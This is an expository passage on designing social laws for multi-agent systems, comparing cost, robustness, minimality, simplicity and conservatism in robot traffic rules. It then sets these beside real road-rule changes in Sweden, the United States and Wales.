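A law that stays in force has a cost at every step, and a designer has to combine these costs too. Alechina and colleagues do this in two ways, by taking the highest cost at any single step or the average cost over the long run. A short pandemic lockdown has a high cost on the first measure, because it severely restricts individual liberty, and a low cost on the second, because the economic loss is small when averaged over a long period.

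They illustrate this with a junction where one car travels north and south and another travels east and west. If both go at once, they crash. A rule that works like a traffic light stops one car at each step, alternating between them. If stopping either car costs 1, the rule costs 1 at every step, so its highest and average costs per step are both 1.

Now suppose the car travelling north and south is an ambulance, and stopping it costs 100 while stopping the other car still costs 1. The cost of the traffic light then alternates between 1 and 100, so its worst step costs 100 and its average is 50.5. A better rule would never restrict the ambulance and would stop the other car on alternate steps, so that the ambulance could cross safely on those steps. The worst step would then cost 1 and the average would be 0.5.

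However, the average can be misleading, because it can improve while the ambulance waits longer. If the rule holds back the other car on only one step in ten, the average falls to 0.1, and with one step in a hundred it falls to 0.01. The ambulance may then wait much longer, but it can still cross eventually, which is all the goal requires. The rule never forbids the ambulance to go, so the average does not count its waiting.

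Alechina and colleagues prove that some problems of this kind have no best rule, because a rule with more memory can always space its prohibitions further apart. They settle for a rule whose average cost is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible. At the junction, a designer would do better to count waiting as a cost or to add a deadline to the goal, for example that the ambulance must be able to cross within four steps.

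### Guaranteed utility and alpha-robustness

The measures so far assign costs to the restrictions. Fernandez and colleagues instead measure how much an agent can count on achieving under the law. Their method applies to environments where actions have uncertain results and agents collect rewards.

The first step is to assume that the other agents follow a default policy, usually doing nothing, so that the agent is effectively alone. The agent then finds the lawful plan with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. This total is its guaranteed utility, *E*. The name is misleading, as Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, because the other agents will not actually do nothing. *E* is a benchmark, the best result the agent could expect if no one interfered.

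Next, all the agents act at once, each following a plan that would be best if it were alone. An agent may have several equally good plans, so for each agent the method uses the combination of plans that gives that agent the lowest expected reward, *F*. The agent then keeps the fraction *F* / *E* of its guaranteed utility. The smallest fraction for any agent is α, the robustness of the system, so every agent can count on at least α × *E*.

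Agents work this way because planning separately is much easier than planning jointly. Ten agents with four possible moves each have more than a million joint moves at every step, but an agent that ignores the others has only its own four to consider. Fernandez and colleagues describe the lost fraction, 1 − α, as what is given up in exchange for this simplification.

A designer needs the product α × *E* because each factor can be high when the law is bad. The following figures are invented:

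| Law | *E* | α | α × *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Moderate | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Very strict | 30 | 1 | 30 |

Comparing laws by *E* alone would favor the loose law, because an agent with no one in its way does best with the most freedom. Using only α would favor the very strict law, as well as the 10-mile-per-hour limit on self-driving cars. Tightening a law often raises α but can never raise *E*, because it only removes plans. The change is worthwhile if it increases the product of *E* and α.

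The four-square grid, where two agents earn a point each for swapping corners, illustrates both factors. Each agent has two two-move routes, one through each free corner. An agent alone on the grid would earn its point by either route, so *E* is 1. But the agents collide if they choose the same free corner, so the worst combination of plans gives 0, and the product is also 0.

A rule that allows only clockwise moves takes one route away from each agent. *E* remains 1 because the other route is just as good, and α is also 1 because the agents now pass through different corners. The guarantee rises from 0 to 1. The guarantee is a worst case, not a forecast. Without the rule, agents that each chose a route by tossing a coin would collide half the time and average half a point.

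To calculate *E* for this grid, the modeller has to move the other agent out of the way, because an agent that did nothing would stay in the corner that is the first agent's goal. Fernandez and colleagues avoid this problem in their larger grids by starting the agents outside the grid and letting them enter when they act.

The guarantee also depends on more than agents obeying the law. A useful law must leave an agent a plan that works whatever the others lawfully do, whereas alpha-robustness assumes that the others also pursue their own goals by the best plans available. Under the clockwise rule, an agent that stayed in its starting corner would break no rule but would keep the other from earning its point. Fernandez and colleagues' figure of 0 without a law does not depend on this assumption, because the other agent may do anything.

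### A rule that agents must move slowly

Fernandez and colleagues tested a speed rule for two agents on grids two squares wide and of various lengths. The rule required both agents always to move slowly. A fast move carried a penalty of 1 but could slip, leaving the agent in a neighbouring square it had not chosen. A slow move carried a penalty of 2 and never slipped. A collision carried a penalty of 100 and ended the run. The researchers measured the penalty that each agent could be sure not to exceed.

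When fast moves never slipped, the rule was useless, because slow moves were no more precise and cost twice as much. When fast moves succeeded only 60% or 80% of the time, the result depended on the task:

| Task | Effect of the slow rule |
|---|---|
| Both agents travel the same way in separate lanes | No difference |
| The agents travel opposite ways in separate lanes | Lower cost |
| The agents swap corners under a clockwise rule | Lower cost on short grids, higher on long ones |
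| The agents swap corners without a clockwise rule | Higher cost |

The length of the grid probably matters because moving slowly adds a penalty of about 1 for each square travelled, while a collision adds 100 however long the grid is. If we ignore the penalty for slips, the slow rule must make a collision about 10 percentage points less likely to be worthwhile on a journey of 10 squares, and about 50 points less likely on a journey of 50.

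Without the clockwise rule, moving precisely didn't help, because the agents could still choose routes that met. The speed rule was therefore like correcting the idle sender, which didn't help until another fault was fixed.

A designer who looked only at α would have approved of the speed rule, because it gave perfect robustness in the first three tasks, even on the long grids where it raised the cost. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that slowing down only when another agent is near might work better, but they did not test this.

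The definition of α does not fit these experiments, because it assumes that all rewards are positive, whereas the agents in the grids incur costs. Suppose a journey costs 10 undisturbed and 110 with a collision. Dividing the disturbed figure by the undisturbed one, as the definition requires, gives 11, although α is meant to be a fraction. Inverting the division gives about 0.09, which looks like a sensible measure of robustness, but multiplying 10 by it gives a cost of 0.9. The designer would have to divide 10 by it to get 110. Fernandez and colleagues say that one could define a version for costs, but they do not write it out.

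Even with positive rewards, α depends on where the scale starts. An agent that gets 5 instead of 10 keeps half its utility. If the designer adds 90 points to every possible total, the agent gets 95 instead of 100 and keeps 95%, although the interference is the same. Comparing laws by the worst-case result *F* for each agent is safer, because it gives the same ranking wherever the scale starts and also works for costs.

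### Fairness, outsiders and goals not yet known

A law can guarantee one agent a high result and still be poor for someone else. Fernandez and colleagues leave it to the designer to balance the agents' interests and to judge whether the agents have reason to accept the law.

Ågotnes gives a second example that shows what can go wrong when a designer adds up the agents' gains. One agent values a certain guarantee at 4, and another values its absence at 3. A law that creates the guarantee has a total gain of 1, and no other law in the example has a higher total, but it leaves the second agent worse off by 3.

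Ågotnes also mentions choosing the law with the highest product of the agents' values. Without a law, the first agent's achieved goals are worth 2 and the second's are worth 4, so the product is 8. Under the law they are worth 6 and 1, so the product falls to 6. Choosing by product would therefore mean rejecting the law, while choosing by sum would mean adopting it, because the sum rises from 6 to 7. The sum is easier to defend if the first agent can pay the second at least 3 in compensation.

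A rule that applies to every agent can still burden some more than others. In Shi and Naumov's model, a ban on an action applies to every agent that has the action, which they regard as building fairness in. But the smoking ban also applies to everyone, and only smokers lose by it. The model would also allow a law that closes one factory in their river example and leaves the other two alone, because each factory's dumping counts as a separate action. Alechina and colleagues' rules can take account of whose turn it is, for example by letting an agent take an action that an earlier prohibition had stopped it from taking, but this spreads the burden over time without reducing it.

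The figures can also leave out harm to people outside the system. A rule against wiping a customer database does not stop agents from interfering with each other, so it cannot raise α × *E* unless the agents' rewards include the customers' loss. The rule may lower α × *E* by removing a quick way to free space. Ågotnes and Wooldridge's formula handles this better because the designer can list the database's safety as a property and give it a value.

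None of these calculations can include a task that no one has thought of yet. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz considered defining the best law as the one that brings the designer the most utility, but rejected this because a law should also let agents adapt when their goals or surroundings change. They prefer to compare the sets of behaviour that laws permit. If two laws are useful and one permits everything the other does and more, the more permissive one is better. This comparison needs no numerical values, but it leaves many laws unranked. For example, it can't rank a clockwise rule against an anticlockwise rule, because each permits something that the other forbids.

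In such cases, the designer can still make a rough estimate by listing tasks the agents might plausibly receive in the next year, then checking how many each law would leave possible and how much effort those tasks would take. For instance, on a circular track where most new deliveries are likely to go from station 5 to station 4, the anticlockwise rule would save each robot nearly a full lap.

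## Choosing how tight the rule should be

Two laws can both be useful in the technical sense and still differ greatly in how long they make each journey. Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws for robots on a square grid, which might represent the aisles of a supermarket or warehouse, are an example.

### Traffic laws for robots on a grid

The grid has *n* rows and *n* columns, and *m* robots move around it. At each step a robot either stays put or moves to a neighbouring square, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes *c* units of each, where *c* is more than 1. Robots receive destinations at random times and must pass through each destination but need not stop there. In the running example, *n* is 100, there are ten robots, *c* is 1.5, and a robot alone on the grid would finish its trip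 in 100 steps.

Traffic Law 1 sends every robot round one fixed loop, which climbs the right-hand column and then snakes back down through all the other squares. The robots all move at every step, so none can catch up with another, and they need no sensors. But they have no choices, and the loop is *n*² squares long, so on a 100-by-100 grid a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

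The natural way to loosen this law is to let robots pick their own routes and give way to the right, as drivers do. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple rules like this quickly lead to deadlock. If four robots reach a crossing at once, each has another on its right, so all four wait forever.

Traffic Law 2 avoids deadlock, but it is more elaborate and requires robots to sense whether the squares around them are occupied. It lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the fine one. The streets are 2*m* squares apart, so in the example they divide the grid into 25 blocks of 20 by 20 squares. The main rules are:

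- On the streets, robots move right along odd rows and left along even rows, down odd columns and up even columns.
- The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
- A robot may change direction only *k* times, where *k* is a small number, before it enters a block.
- A robot may not stop unless the robot in front has stopped or another rule requires it.
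- Inside a block, a robot travels along the bottom row to the far end and waits there for 2*n* + *ckm* steps. It then crosses to the opposite corner in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, visiting its destination on the way, and leaves by a fixed path.

The last rule prevents collisions inside a block. The shortest route to the opposite corner takes 4*m* − 2 steps, so every step has to bring the robot one square closer, although it can choose among many such routes. A robot that set out earlier is therefore always closer to the corner than one that set out later, so the two cannot be on the same square.

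The long wait gives the other robots time to reach their goals. A waiting robot can switch off its engine, so it loses time but no energy. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that under this law a trip of *t* steps takes at most *t* + 2*n* steps, plus lower-order terms, or about 300 steps in the example. A trip that is long compared with the number of robots uses hardly any more energy than it would on an empty grid.

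Traffic Law 3 is the same law without the long wait. A trip takes about *ct* steps, as if every move were a restart, which comes to 150 in the example. Counting only the main terms, Law 3 is faster than Law 2 whenever (*c* − 1)*t* is less than 2*n*. The longest direct trip on this grid is 198 steps, so Law 3 is faster for every trip if *c* is 2 or less. If *c* is 3, it is faster only for trips shorter than 100 steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that can restart quickly and efficiently may matter more than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate. But a designer who cares mainly about energy may prefer Law 2.

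They also adapt Law 2 for robots that prefer different speeds, by assigning a speed to each street. If preferred speeds range from 1 to 5 and the designer provides four speeds, every robot can stay within 1 of its preferred speed, except over a small part of its journey. Adding more speeds gives a closer match but makes that part longer.

Traffic Law 5 treats the whole grid as a single block. From a square near the bottom right corner, each robot takes any shortest route to the top left corner, staying off the top row until it gets there. It then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. A lap takes 4*n* − 4 steps, so a robot reaches any destination within 400 steps in the example. The robots need no sensors and never stop. There can be nearly *n* of them, whereas for their Law 2 results Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that the number of robots grows no faster than the square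 root of *n*.

The drawback is that a robot with several destinations may need more than one lap, because it can move only up or left while crossing the grid. It can visit two randomly placed destinations in a single crossing about half the time, and three about one time in six.

| Law | Sensing needed | Bound on a trip of *t* steps | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one fixed loop | None | About *n*² | About 10,000 |
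| 2: one-way streets with a long wait | Neighbouring squares | *t* + 2*n* + lower-order terms | About 300 |
| 3: one-way streets without the wait | Neighbouring squares | About *ct* | About 150 |
| 5: free routes up and left | None | 4*n* | At most 400 |

### What the bounds leave out

The figures for Laws 2 and 3 are asymptotic. They leave out lower-order terms, which become a negligible share of the total as the grid grows but may be substantial on any particular grid. If *k* is 2 in the example, the compulsory wait is 230 steps rather than 200, and crossing the block takes another 38, so a real trip could take well over 300 steps. Those 38 steps are 19% of 2*n*. On a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 with 100 robots, the crossing would take 398 steps, but that is only 2% of 2*n*.

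Southey, in *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, simulated a slightly modified version of Law 2 with eight robots on a 48-by-48 grid. The robots never collided in ten million steps, and they took an average of 158 steps to reach each goal. The direct distance between two random squares is about 32 steps, so the main terms of the bound come to only 128. The robots moved about 129 squares per goal, four times the direct distance, although in theory long trips waste almost no movement. One reason is that crossing a block took 30 steps, nearly as long as an average direct trip.

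The bounds for Laws 1 and 5 have no hidden terms. A designer with a small grid should therefore simulate Laws 2 and 3 before choosing either over Law 5.

### How sensing and crowding affect the choice

The rule can be looser when agents can sense more of their surroundings. Robots that can see their neighbours can queue at junctions, so the designer doesn't have to fix every movement in advance. Similarly, a software agent that can tell which files others have open might safely edit any file not in use. Without that information, it may have to stay in its own folder.

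However, most of the improvement from 10,000 steps to 150 came from better design rather than more sensing. Law 5 needs no more sensing than Law 1, yet it cuts the longest trip to 400 steps and gives robots a choice of routes. A designer who finds a law too tight should therefore look for a better law that needs no extra sensing before paying for sensors.

The looser laws also need more empty space. Law 1 would work with a robot on every square, because the robots could all move round the loop together. Law 5 needs most of the grid to be empty, and Law 2 needs it to be emptier still. A law that suits ten robots may be unsafe or unworkable with a thousand.

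### Minimal laws

*Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) introduced the preference for the more permissive of two useful laws. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law permits everything it permits and something more. A minimal law stops being useful if the designer removes one or more of its restrictions without adding a restriction elsewhere.

The circular track of *n* stations shows how this works. Suppose each robot can see whether the two stations ahead and the two behind are occupied. The rule that everyone always moves clockwise is useful but not minimal. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz replace it with two restrictions:

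- A robot may not stay where it is if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A robot may move anticlockwise only if both of the stations behind it are free.

Moving clockwise is always allowed. If robot A is directly behind robot B, B has to move on, so A can safely take its place. If one empty station separates them, B may stay but may not move back into it, because A might be about to enter it. If two empty stations separate them, A can move forward while B moves back, and they end up side by side.

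The law is minimal because permitting anything more would endanger a robot that moves clockwise. For example, if B were allowed to stay put with A directly behind it, A might run into B. The designer would then have to forbid A from moving clockwise, so the new law would no longer permit everything the old one did.

On a track with 100 stations, a robot whose destination is directly behind it can now get there in one step instead of 99, provided the two stations behind it are free. But another robot may follow it closely all the way round, forcing it to keep moving clockwise. The minimal law therefore gives robots more options without improving the worst case.

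Those opportunities matter when the agents' tasks change, as the grid laws show. Law 2 forbids unnecessary stops, which is fine for robots that only travel. But if a robot has to stop and assemble something, the designer needs to set aside areas for workstations. A robot with no destination might have to keep moving unless the designer gives it somewhere to rest.

In a second example, computers must agree on a value, 0 or 1, by a deadline. Under a strict law, one computer, called the general, announces its value in the first round, and the others adopt it and never change it. Under Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's minimal law, any computer may be the first to announce a value, provided it announces its own initial value. If no computer has announced a value one round before the deadline, the general must do so. By the deadline, every computer adopts the majority value from the first round in which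 any computer made an announcement, or 0 if there is a tie.

The minimal law lets the computers with the strongest interest in the decision settle it, and lets all of them act on other values in the meantime. Under the strict law, all the computers know the answer after one round, whereas under the minimal law they can't be sure they have agreed until the deadline.

### Loosening a law without breaking existing plans

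A looser law can be useful and still disrupt agents that were working well. Suppose one agent writes files in an old or a new format, and another reads them with an old program, which handles only the old format, or a new program, which handles both. If the law bans the new format, the reader can use either program. If the designer lifts the ban, the reader can still succeed by using the new program, so the looser law is still useful. But a reader that keeps using the old program may now fail.

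Fitoussi and Tennenholtz use an abstract example with the same structure to define a minimally preserving law, which is a useful law that the designer cannot loosen without making some previously reliable plan unreliable. The law that bans the new format is minimally preserving but not minimal. Every minimal law is also minimally preserving, because loosening it at all would make it useless. On the circular track, changing from the all-clockwise rule to the minimal law also preserves existing plans, since a robot that always moves clockwise remains safe and still reaches every station. A designer who inherits many agents has good reason to loosen a law only in ways that keep their plans reliable.

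### Simple laws

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's other criterion, simplicity, concerns how many distinctions an agent has to make to obey a law. They group an agent's states by which actions the law permits in them. One law is simpler than another if it merges some of the other law's groups and splits none of them. They call a useful law simple if no simpler law is also useful.

The all-clockwise rule has one group, because the same action is required everywhere. The minimal law on the track has three:

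| Stations behind the robot | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| Nearest one occupied | Clockwise |
| Nearest one free, next one occupied | Clockwise or stay |
| Both free | Clockwise, stay or anticlockwise |

Simple laws suit agents with poor or unreliable sensors. On a two-lane country road, drivers may overtake if nothing is coming the other way, but how well they can follow this rule depends on how far they can see. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz suggest that forbidding overtaking altogether would probably be better at night for drivers with weak headlamps. They also expect that agents would learn a simple law faster and that designers could write it more briefly.

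A simple law can be permissive. If every action were always safe, a law that forbade nothing would treat all circumstances as one group. But when some actions are safe only in certain circumstances, an agent that can't recognise those circumstances has to avoid the actions altogether.

For this reason, no law for the circular track is both simple and minimal. The designer can simplify any law with more than one group into the all-clockwise rule. A rule that permits the same two or three moves everywhere can't prevent collisions, and a rule that permits only one move is stricter than necessary whenever the neighbouring stations are empty.

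The conflict arises only because the robots have sensors. If they couldn't see one another, the all-clockwise rule would be minimal as well as simple, because a robot that doesn't know whether another is right behind it can never safely stop or turn back. With sensors, the rule is still safe but stricter than it needs to be.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that a variant of Traffic Law 5 is both simple and minimal on the square grid when robots know only their own position. Robots travel down the left-hand column and right along the bottom row, then move up or left as they choose across most of the grid until they reach the top left corner. The law has five groups of states and prevents collisions among up to 4(*n* − 1) robots on an *n*-by-*n* grid, or 396 on a 100-by-100 grid. The designer can't merge any groups without making some square unreachable or a move impossible, and can't permit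 another move without risking a collision.

*Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that monitor simulated traffic and write rules after conflicts. An earlier program, IRON, would combine rules about giving way to ambulances, police cars and fire engines into one rule for all emergency vehicles, but only after it had made all three separate rules. If no fire engine was ever involved in a conflict, IRON never made the general rule.

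Their new program, SIMON, can combine two rules that work well without waiting for the third. The result is shorter and easier to apply, but it restricts drivers who meet fire engines, with no evidence that this is necessary. The guess is sensible for fire engines, but the same method would extend rules about ambulances and cars to all vehicles, including bicycles, because that is the narrowest category containing both. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues later made preserving the agents' freedom a separate aim, alongside keeping the rules compact, in *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (2015).

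### Changing the system as little as possible

Minimality and simplicity don't account for how agents behave now. *Conservative Social Laws* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2012) argues that a law should achieve its objective with the smallest possible change to the existing system, because people are more likely to accept such a law and it may cost less to implement.

This requires a measure of change, and the most direct one counts the transitions a law removes. If the system starts without a law, the useful law that removes the fewest transitions is always minimal, because any looser useful law would remove fewer. But some minimal laws may remove more transitions than others.

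A count of the transitions a rule removes can also include some whose removal makes no practical difference. In Ågotnes and colleagues' example, an administrator lends a laptop to the director or to one of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. If nobody cares which teacher has it, forbidding the administrator to hand it directly to one particular teacher changes nothing important. One of their measures therefore treats states as identical if they differ in no relevant property before counting the transitions removed.

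Other measures start from a list of features that the designer does not want to lose. The distance can be the number of features lost, or the rank of the most important feature lost. Suppose the director can either keep the laptop or return it, and the designer wants to remove this choice. A law against keeping the laptop and a law against returning it each remove one transition, so they tie when measured by the number of transitions removed. But under the second law, the laptop may never come back. If the most important feature is that the laptop can always return to the administrator, ranking by features clearly favours the first law.

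The ranking also has a weakness, because it scores a law that destroys every feature except the most important one above a law that destroys only that one. This makes sense only if losing the most important feature is worse than losing all the others combined, however many there are.

Conservatism is most helpful when several laws are equally good in other respects. Minimality gives no reason to prefer a clockwise rule to an anticlockwise one, but if most robots already travel clockwise, the clockwise rule requires less reprogramming. Ågotnes and colleagues support their principle by analogy with human societies but do not test whether conservative laws are more readily accepted. The principle can also favour keeping a bad law. If the robots on a track already obey the all-clockwise rule, the most conservative choice is to leave it in place, even if they have since acquired good sensors.

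### Loose or strict

The case for the loosest sufficient law is that an unnecessary restriction benefits nobody and may block a task that the designer didn't foresee. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz add that a less restrictive law may be easier to enforce. That seems plausible where agents choose whether to obey, since they have less to gain by breaking a looser law.

A stricter law is easier to check. Anyone who sees a robot move can tell whether it obeyed the all-clockwise rule. To check the minimal law, an inspector also has to know whether the two stations behind the robot were free at that moment. A stricter law also makes the robots' movements easier to predict. Under the all-clockwise rule, an observer can calculate where every robot will be 500 steps from now. Under the minimal law, a robot with free stations behind it may do any of three things at the next step.

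But a stricter rule does not always make a system more robust. Robots that follow the all-clockwise rule without sensors are not exposed to sensor faults, but if one breaks down, the next will run into it. A robot with sensors could stop in time, if the rule allowed it to.

Crowding helps determine whether a looser rule is worth the extra complexity. On a track of 100 stations with ten robots in random positions, both stations behind a given robot are free about 83% of the time, so permission to turn back would often be useful. With 50 robots the figure is 25%, and with 90 it is about 1%. Keeping the all-clockwise rule on a crowded track would therefore sacrifice little.

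How tight the rule should be also depends on how much risk the designer can accept. *Non-Deterministic Social Laws* argues that ordinary social laws can be too restrictive because they apply even when conflict is acceptably unlikely, and proposes laws suited to how agents are expected to behave. As a rough estimate, if ten robots on the 100-by-100 grid were equally likely to be on any square at any time, a robot making a 100-step trip would have about 0.09 collisions on average. Law 3 adds about 50 steps to the trip and Law 2 at least 200. Law 3 would therefore be worthwhile only if a collision were worse for each robot than a delay of about 560 steps, and Law 2 only if it were worse than a delay of about 2,200. Either law might be justified for robots that a collision would wreck, but not for programs that can try again.

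A designer can also combine the two approaches. Briggs and Cook (1995), in *Flexible Social Laws*, let agents start with strict laws and switch to more lenient ones when they can't otherwise reach their goals. According to their analysis, this keeps most of the reduction in planning and communication, except in the worst case, without making goals unreachable. The resulting plans may not be the best possible, however, and an agent under the lenient law may do things that others, still relying on the strict one, do not expect. The approach is therefore safest when agents can tell which law the others are following, or when the lenient law preserves the plans they already rely on.

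## What road traffic rules show about benefit and cost

A designer can calculate how much delay a law causes on a robot grid and how many collisions it prevents. Researchers have estimated both effects on real roads from what happened after governments changed the rules for millions of drivers.

### Choosing a side of the road, and changing it

Keeping to one side of the road hardly burdens drivers, because either side works if everybody uses it. The keep-right rule for robots relies on the same fact. But changing sides is expensive for a country, as it was for Sweden when it moved from left to right on 3 September 1967.

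Before Sweden switched to driving on the right, it was the only country on the European mainland that drove on the left. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, reports that accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden were rising faster than cross-border traffic. Planners attributed this to the difference in rules. Neither side of the road was better in itself, so the main benefit of switching was that Sweden would share a convention with its neighbours.

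The estimated cost of switching to right-hand traffic rose the longer Sweden waited. It was 16 million kronor for a switch in 1943 and 215 million for one in 1959. The Swedish government's bill, *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition till riksdagen angående övergång till högertrafik* (1963), gave an estimate of about 400 million. By 1967 the estimate was over 600 million kronor ($120 million), or about $60 for each of the country's two million motor vehicles. Inflation explains part of the rise, but Sweden had also acquired more vehicles and roads that depended on the old rule.

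Just over half of the money went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles, about 40% on streets, roads and traffic controls, and about 5% on information and training. Some of the spending would have happened anyway. For example, more than half of the 4,020 new buses replaced vehicles that were due for retirement.

Sweden could not phase in its switch to driving on the right, because a road where some drivers keep left and others keep right is worse than one where everyone keeps to the same side. Traffic stopped for five hours in most of the country and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm. Practising beforehand would not have helped. In simulations, drivers who switched from left to right and back made more mistakes than drivers who stayed on the left.

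Baldwin reports that in the first two months, fatal accidents were well below average for the time of year and total accidents were about average. But the government had also lowered speed limits, and nearly 150,000 volunteers had helped at busy crossings in the first days. MoneyWeek's *3 September 1967* reports that insurance claims fell after the switch but returned to their earlier level after two years. The early gain probably came from extra caution, so the first months were a poor measure of the new rule's effect.

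### Raising a speed limit in the United States

Unlike the rule about which side of the road to drive on, speed limits take time from drivers every day. In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, while urban interstates had to stay at 55. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) estimated how much time drivers saved because of the change and how many more people died.

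Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that the higher limit raised speeds by about 3.5%, or 2 miles per hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In the version published in 2004, they put the rise in speed at about 4%, or 2.5 miles per hour. Speeds rose much less than the limit did, presumably because many drivers were already going faster than 55. The text of a rule is therefore a poor guide to its benefit or cost, because both depend on how much the rule changes behaviour.

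In the 21 states that raised the speed limit and had complete data, travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. That is a little over 14 years, counting day and night. If the people who died would on average have lived longer than that, the higher limit took away more hours of life than it saved in travel.

At the average hourly wage, the time saved was worth $1.54 million per death in 1997 prices. Ashenfelter and Greenstone reason that a state would not have raised its speed limit unless it valued the hours more than the lives, so these states valued preventing one death at no more than that amount. The sampling error could be about a third of the estimate. They also estimated this value directly from differences in the states' choices. Most of those estimates were lower, but they were very imprecise.

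The argument depends on states having known roughly what would happen. A state that expected few extra deaths may have valued lives much more highly than its decision suggests. The estimate of hours saved per death does not depend on what the states believed, so it is more useful to a designer. An operator who loosens a rule for software agents could similarly calculate how many hours of agents' time the change saves for each dataset lost.

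### Lowering a speed limit in Wales

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on restricted roads from 30 to 20 miles per hour. These are mostly residential or busy pedestrian streets with street lights. Local authorities could keep the old limit on suitable roads.

The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) had forecast the effects. It assumed that traffic moving freely would slow from 31 to 26 miles per hour, and that queues and junctions added 46 seconds to every mile both before and after the change. Average speed would then fall from 22.2 to 19.5 miles per hour, so each affected mile would take about 22 seconds longer. The average trip would take slightly less than a minute longer. The memorandum valued the effects over 30 years as follows:

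| Effect | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Longer journeys | −£6.4 billion | −£8.9 billion to −£2.7 billion |
| Fewer casualties | £1.4 billion | £0.5 billion to £2.5 billion |
| More cycling and walking | £0.5 billion | £0.2 billion to £0.9 billion |
| New signs and other direct costs | −£0.03 billion | Not given |

The net loss is about £4.5 billion, yet the responsible minister declared that the benefits justified the costs. The memorandum leaves out some benefits, such as less noise and higher property values, because the evidence was too weak to price them. But it states that even benefits three times as large would not outweigh the central estimate for lost time.

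The result depends mostly on the value of very short delays. About three quarters of the cost of lost time comes from trips lengthened by less than two minutes. The standard method values sixty one-minute delays the same as one hour-long delay, although some studies have found that people place little or no value on differences of less than five minutes. On the memorandum's figures, the limit would break even if lost time were worth about 29% of the standard value.

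The calculation also has an odd consequence, because weaker effects on speed look better:

| Fall in average speed | Net value over 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mph | −£0.5 billion |
| 1.3 mph | −£2.0 billion |
| 2.7 mph (central estimate) | −£4.5 billion |
| 5.8 mph | −£13.9 billion |

These figures imply that the best limit is one drivers almost entirely ignore, because the calculation treats every affected mile alike. According to the memorandum, the limit could do much better if it slowed traffic mainly where people are most likely to get hurt. By its calculation, the same safety benefit would cover the costs if journeys on the affected roads took only 3% longer. Exceptions for well-engineered main roads help to focus the limit in this way, and councils have since returned some more roads to 30 mph.

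The forecast delay in Wales was 1.1 minutes per person per day, or some 21 million hours a year for about 3.1 million people. The forecast benefit was 9 fewer deaths, 98 fewer serious injuries and 219 fewer slight injuries a year. The Welsh government therefore expected people to lose about 2.3 million hours for each death prevented, roughly 18 times the number of hours that American travellers saved for each additional death. This comparison is rough, and the gap would be smaller if it included injuries, cycling and walking, but it shows that two governments can value the same kind of trade very differently.

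### What has happened to Welsh casualties

The statistics combine 20 mph and 30 mph roads because nearly all the 30 mph roads became 20 mph roads. According to the Welsh Government, the police recorded 1,469 collisions on these roads in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2022 but 2% more than in 2024. The Welsh Government's press release *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* (29 October 2026) reports that in the most recent quarter, April to June, collisions on these roads were 37% lower than in the same months of 2023, and casualties were 35% lower.

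Collisions had already been declining for a decade, so a comparison of before and after exaggerates the effect. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) therefore compared Wales with England and Scotland, where individual highway authorities decide whether to introduce 20 mph limits. It used averages over four quarters to smooth out the seasons:

| Roads | Change in collisions, second quarter of 2023 to end of 2024 |
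|---|---|
| Wales, 20 and 30 mph | −22.5% |
| Wales, all others | −0.2% |
| England, 20 and 30 mph | −4.7% |
| Scotland, 20 and 30 mph | +1.5% |

If Wales would otherwise have followed England, the limit accounts for about 18 percentage points of the fall. Based on the 1,886 collisions in 2022, that is about 335 fewer collisions a year. Each would have hurt at least one person, so the benefit so far is at least in line with the forecast average of 326 fewer casualties a year. The number of serious injuries prevented is harder to estimate because two of the four Welsh police forces have changed how they record severity. Transport for Wales, which monitors the policy, wants at least three years of collision data for a robust assessment, and the final evaluation is due in 2029.

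The choice of roads to count also matters. Deaths across all Welsh roads rose by seven in 2025, to 91. *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* (Price, 2026) reports that the additional deaths were on 60 and 70 mph roads, where the default limit does not apply. Opponents had cited the rise as proof that the limit had failed. Small yearly counts of deaths also vary a good deal by chance.

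The speed limit seems to have helped the people it restricts. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports that people inside vehicles benefited more than any other group of road users. Drivers lose time under the limit, but the drivers around them also slow down.

### Replacing a crossroads with a roundabout

A speed limit makes travel safer but slower, partly because it leaves the road layout unchanged. Replacing a crossroads with a roundabout can make travel both safer and faster.

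At a crossroads of two ordinary two-way streets, each driver can turn left, turn right or go straight on, which gives twelve possible movements. Their paths cross at 16 points, join at 8 and separate at 8, so there are 32 places where two cars could meet. At a roundabout with one lane, all cars circulate in the same direction. They join the circle at four points and leave it at four, and no paths cross. This removes the places where one car can hit another side-on at full speed. The curve also forces drivers to slow down.

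A roundabout can save time because a driver has to wait only if a car is coming, whereas at a red light a driver has to wait even when the other road is empty. Cars already in the circle need priority so that they can clear it. If they had to give way to cars entering, the circle could fill up until nobody was able to leave, the same kind of deadlock as among robots that give way to the right.

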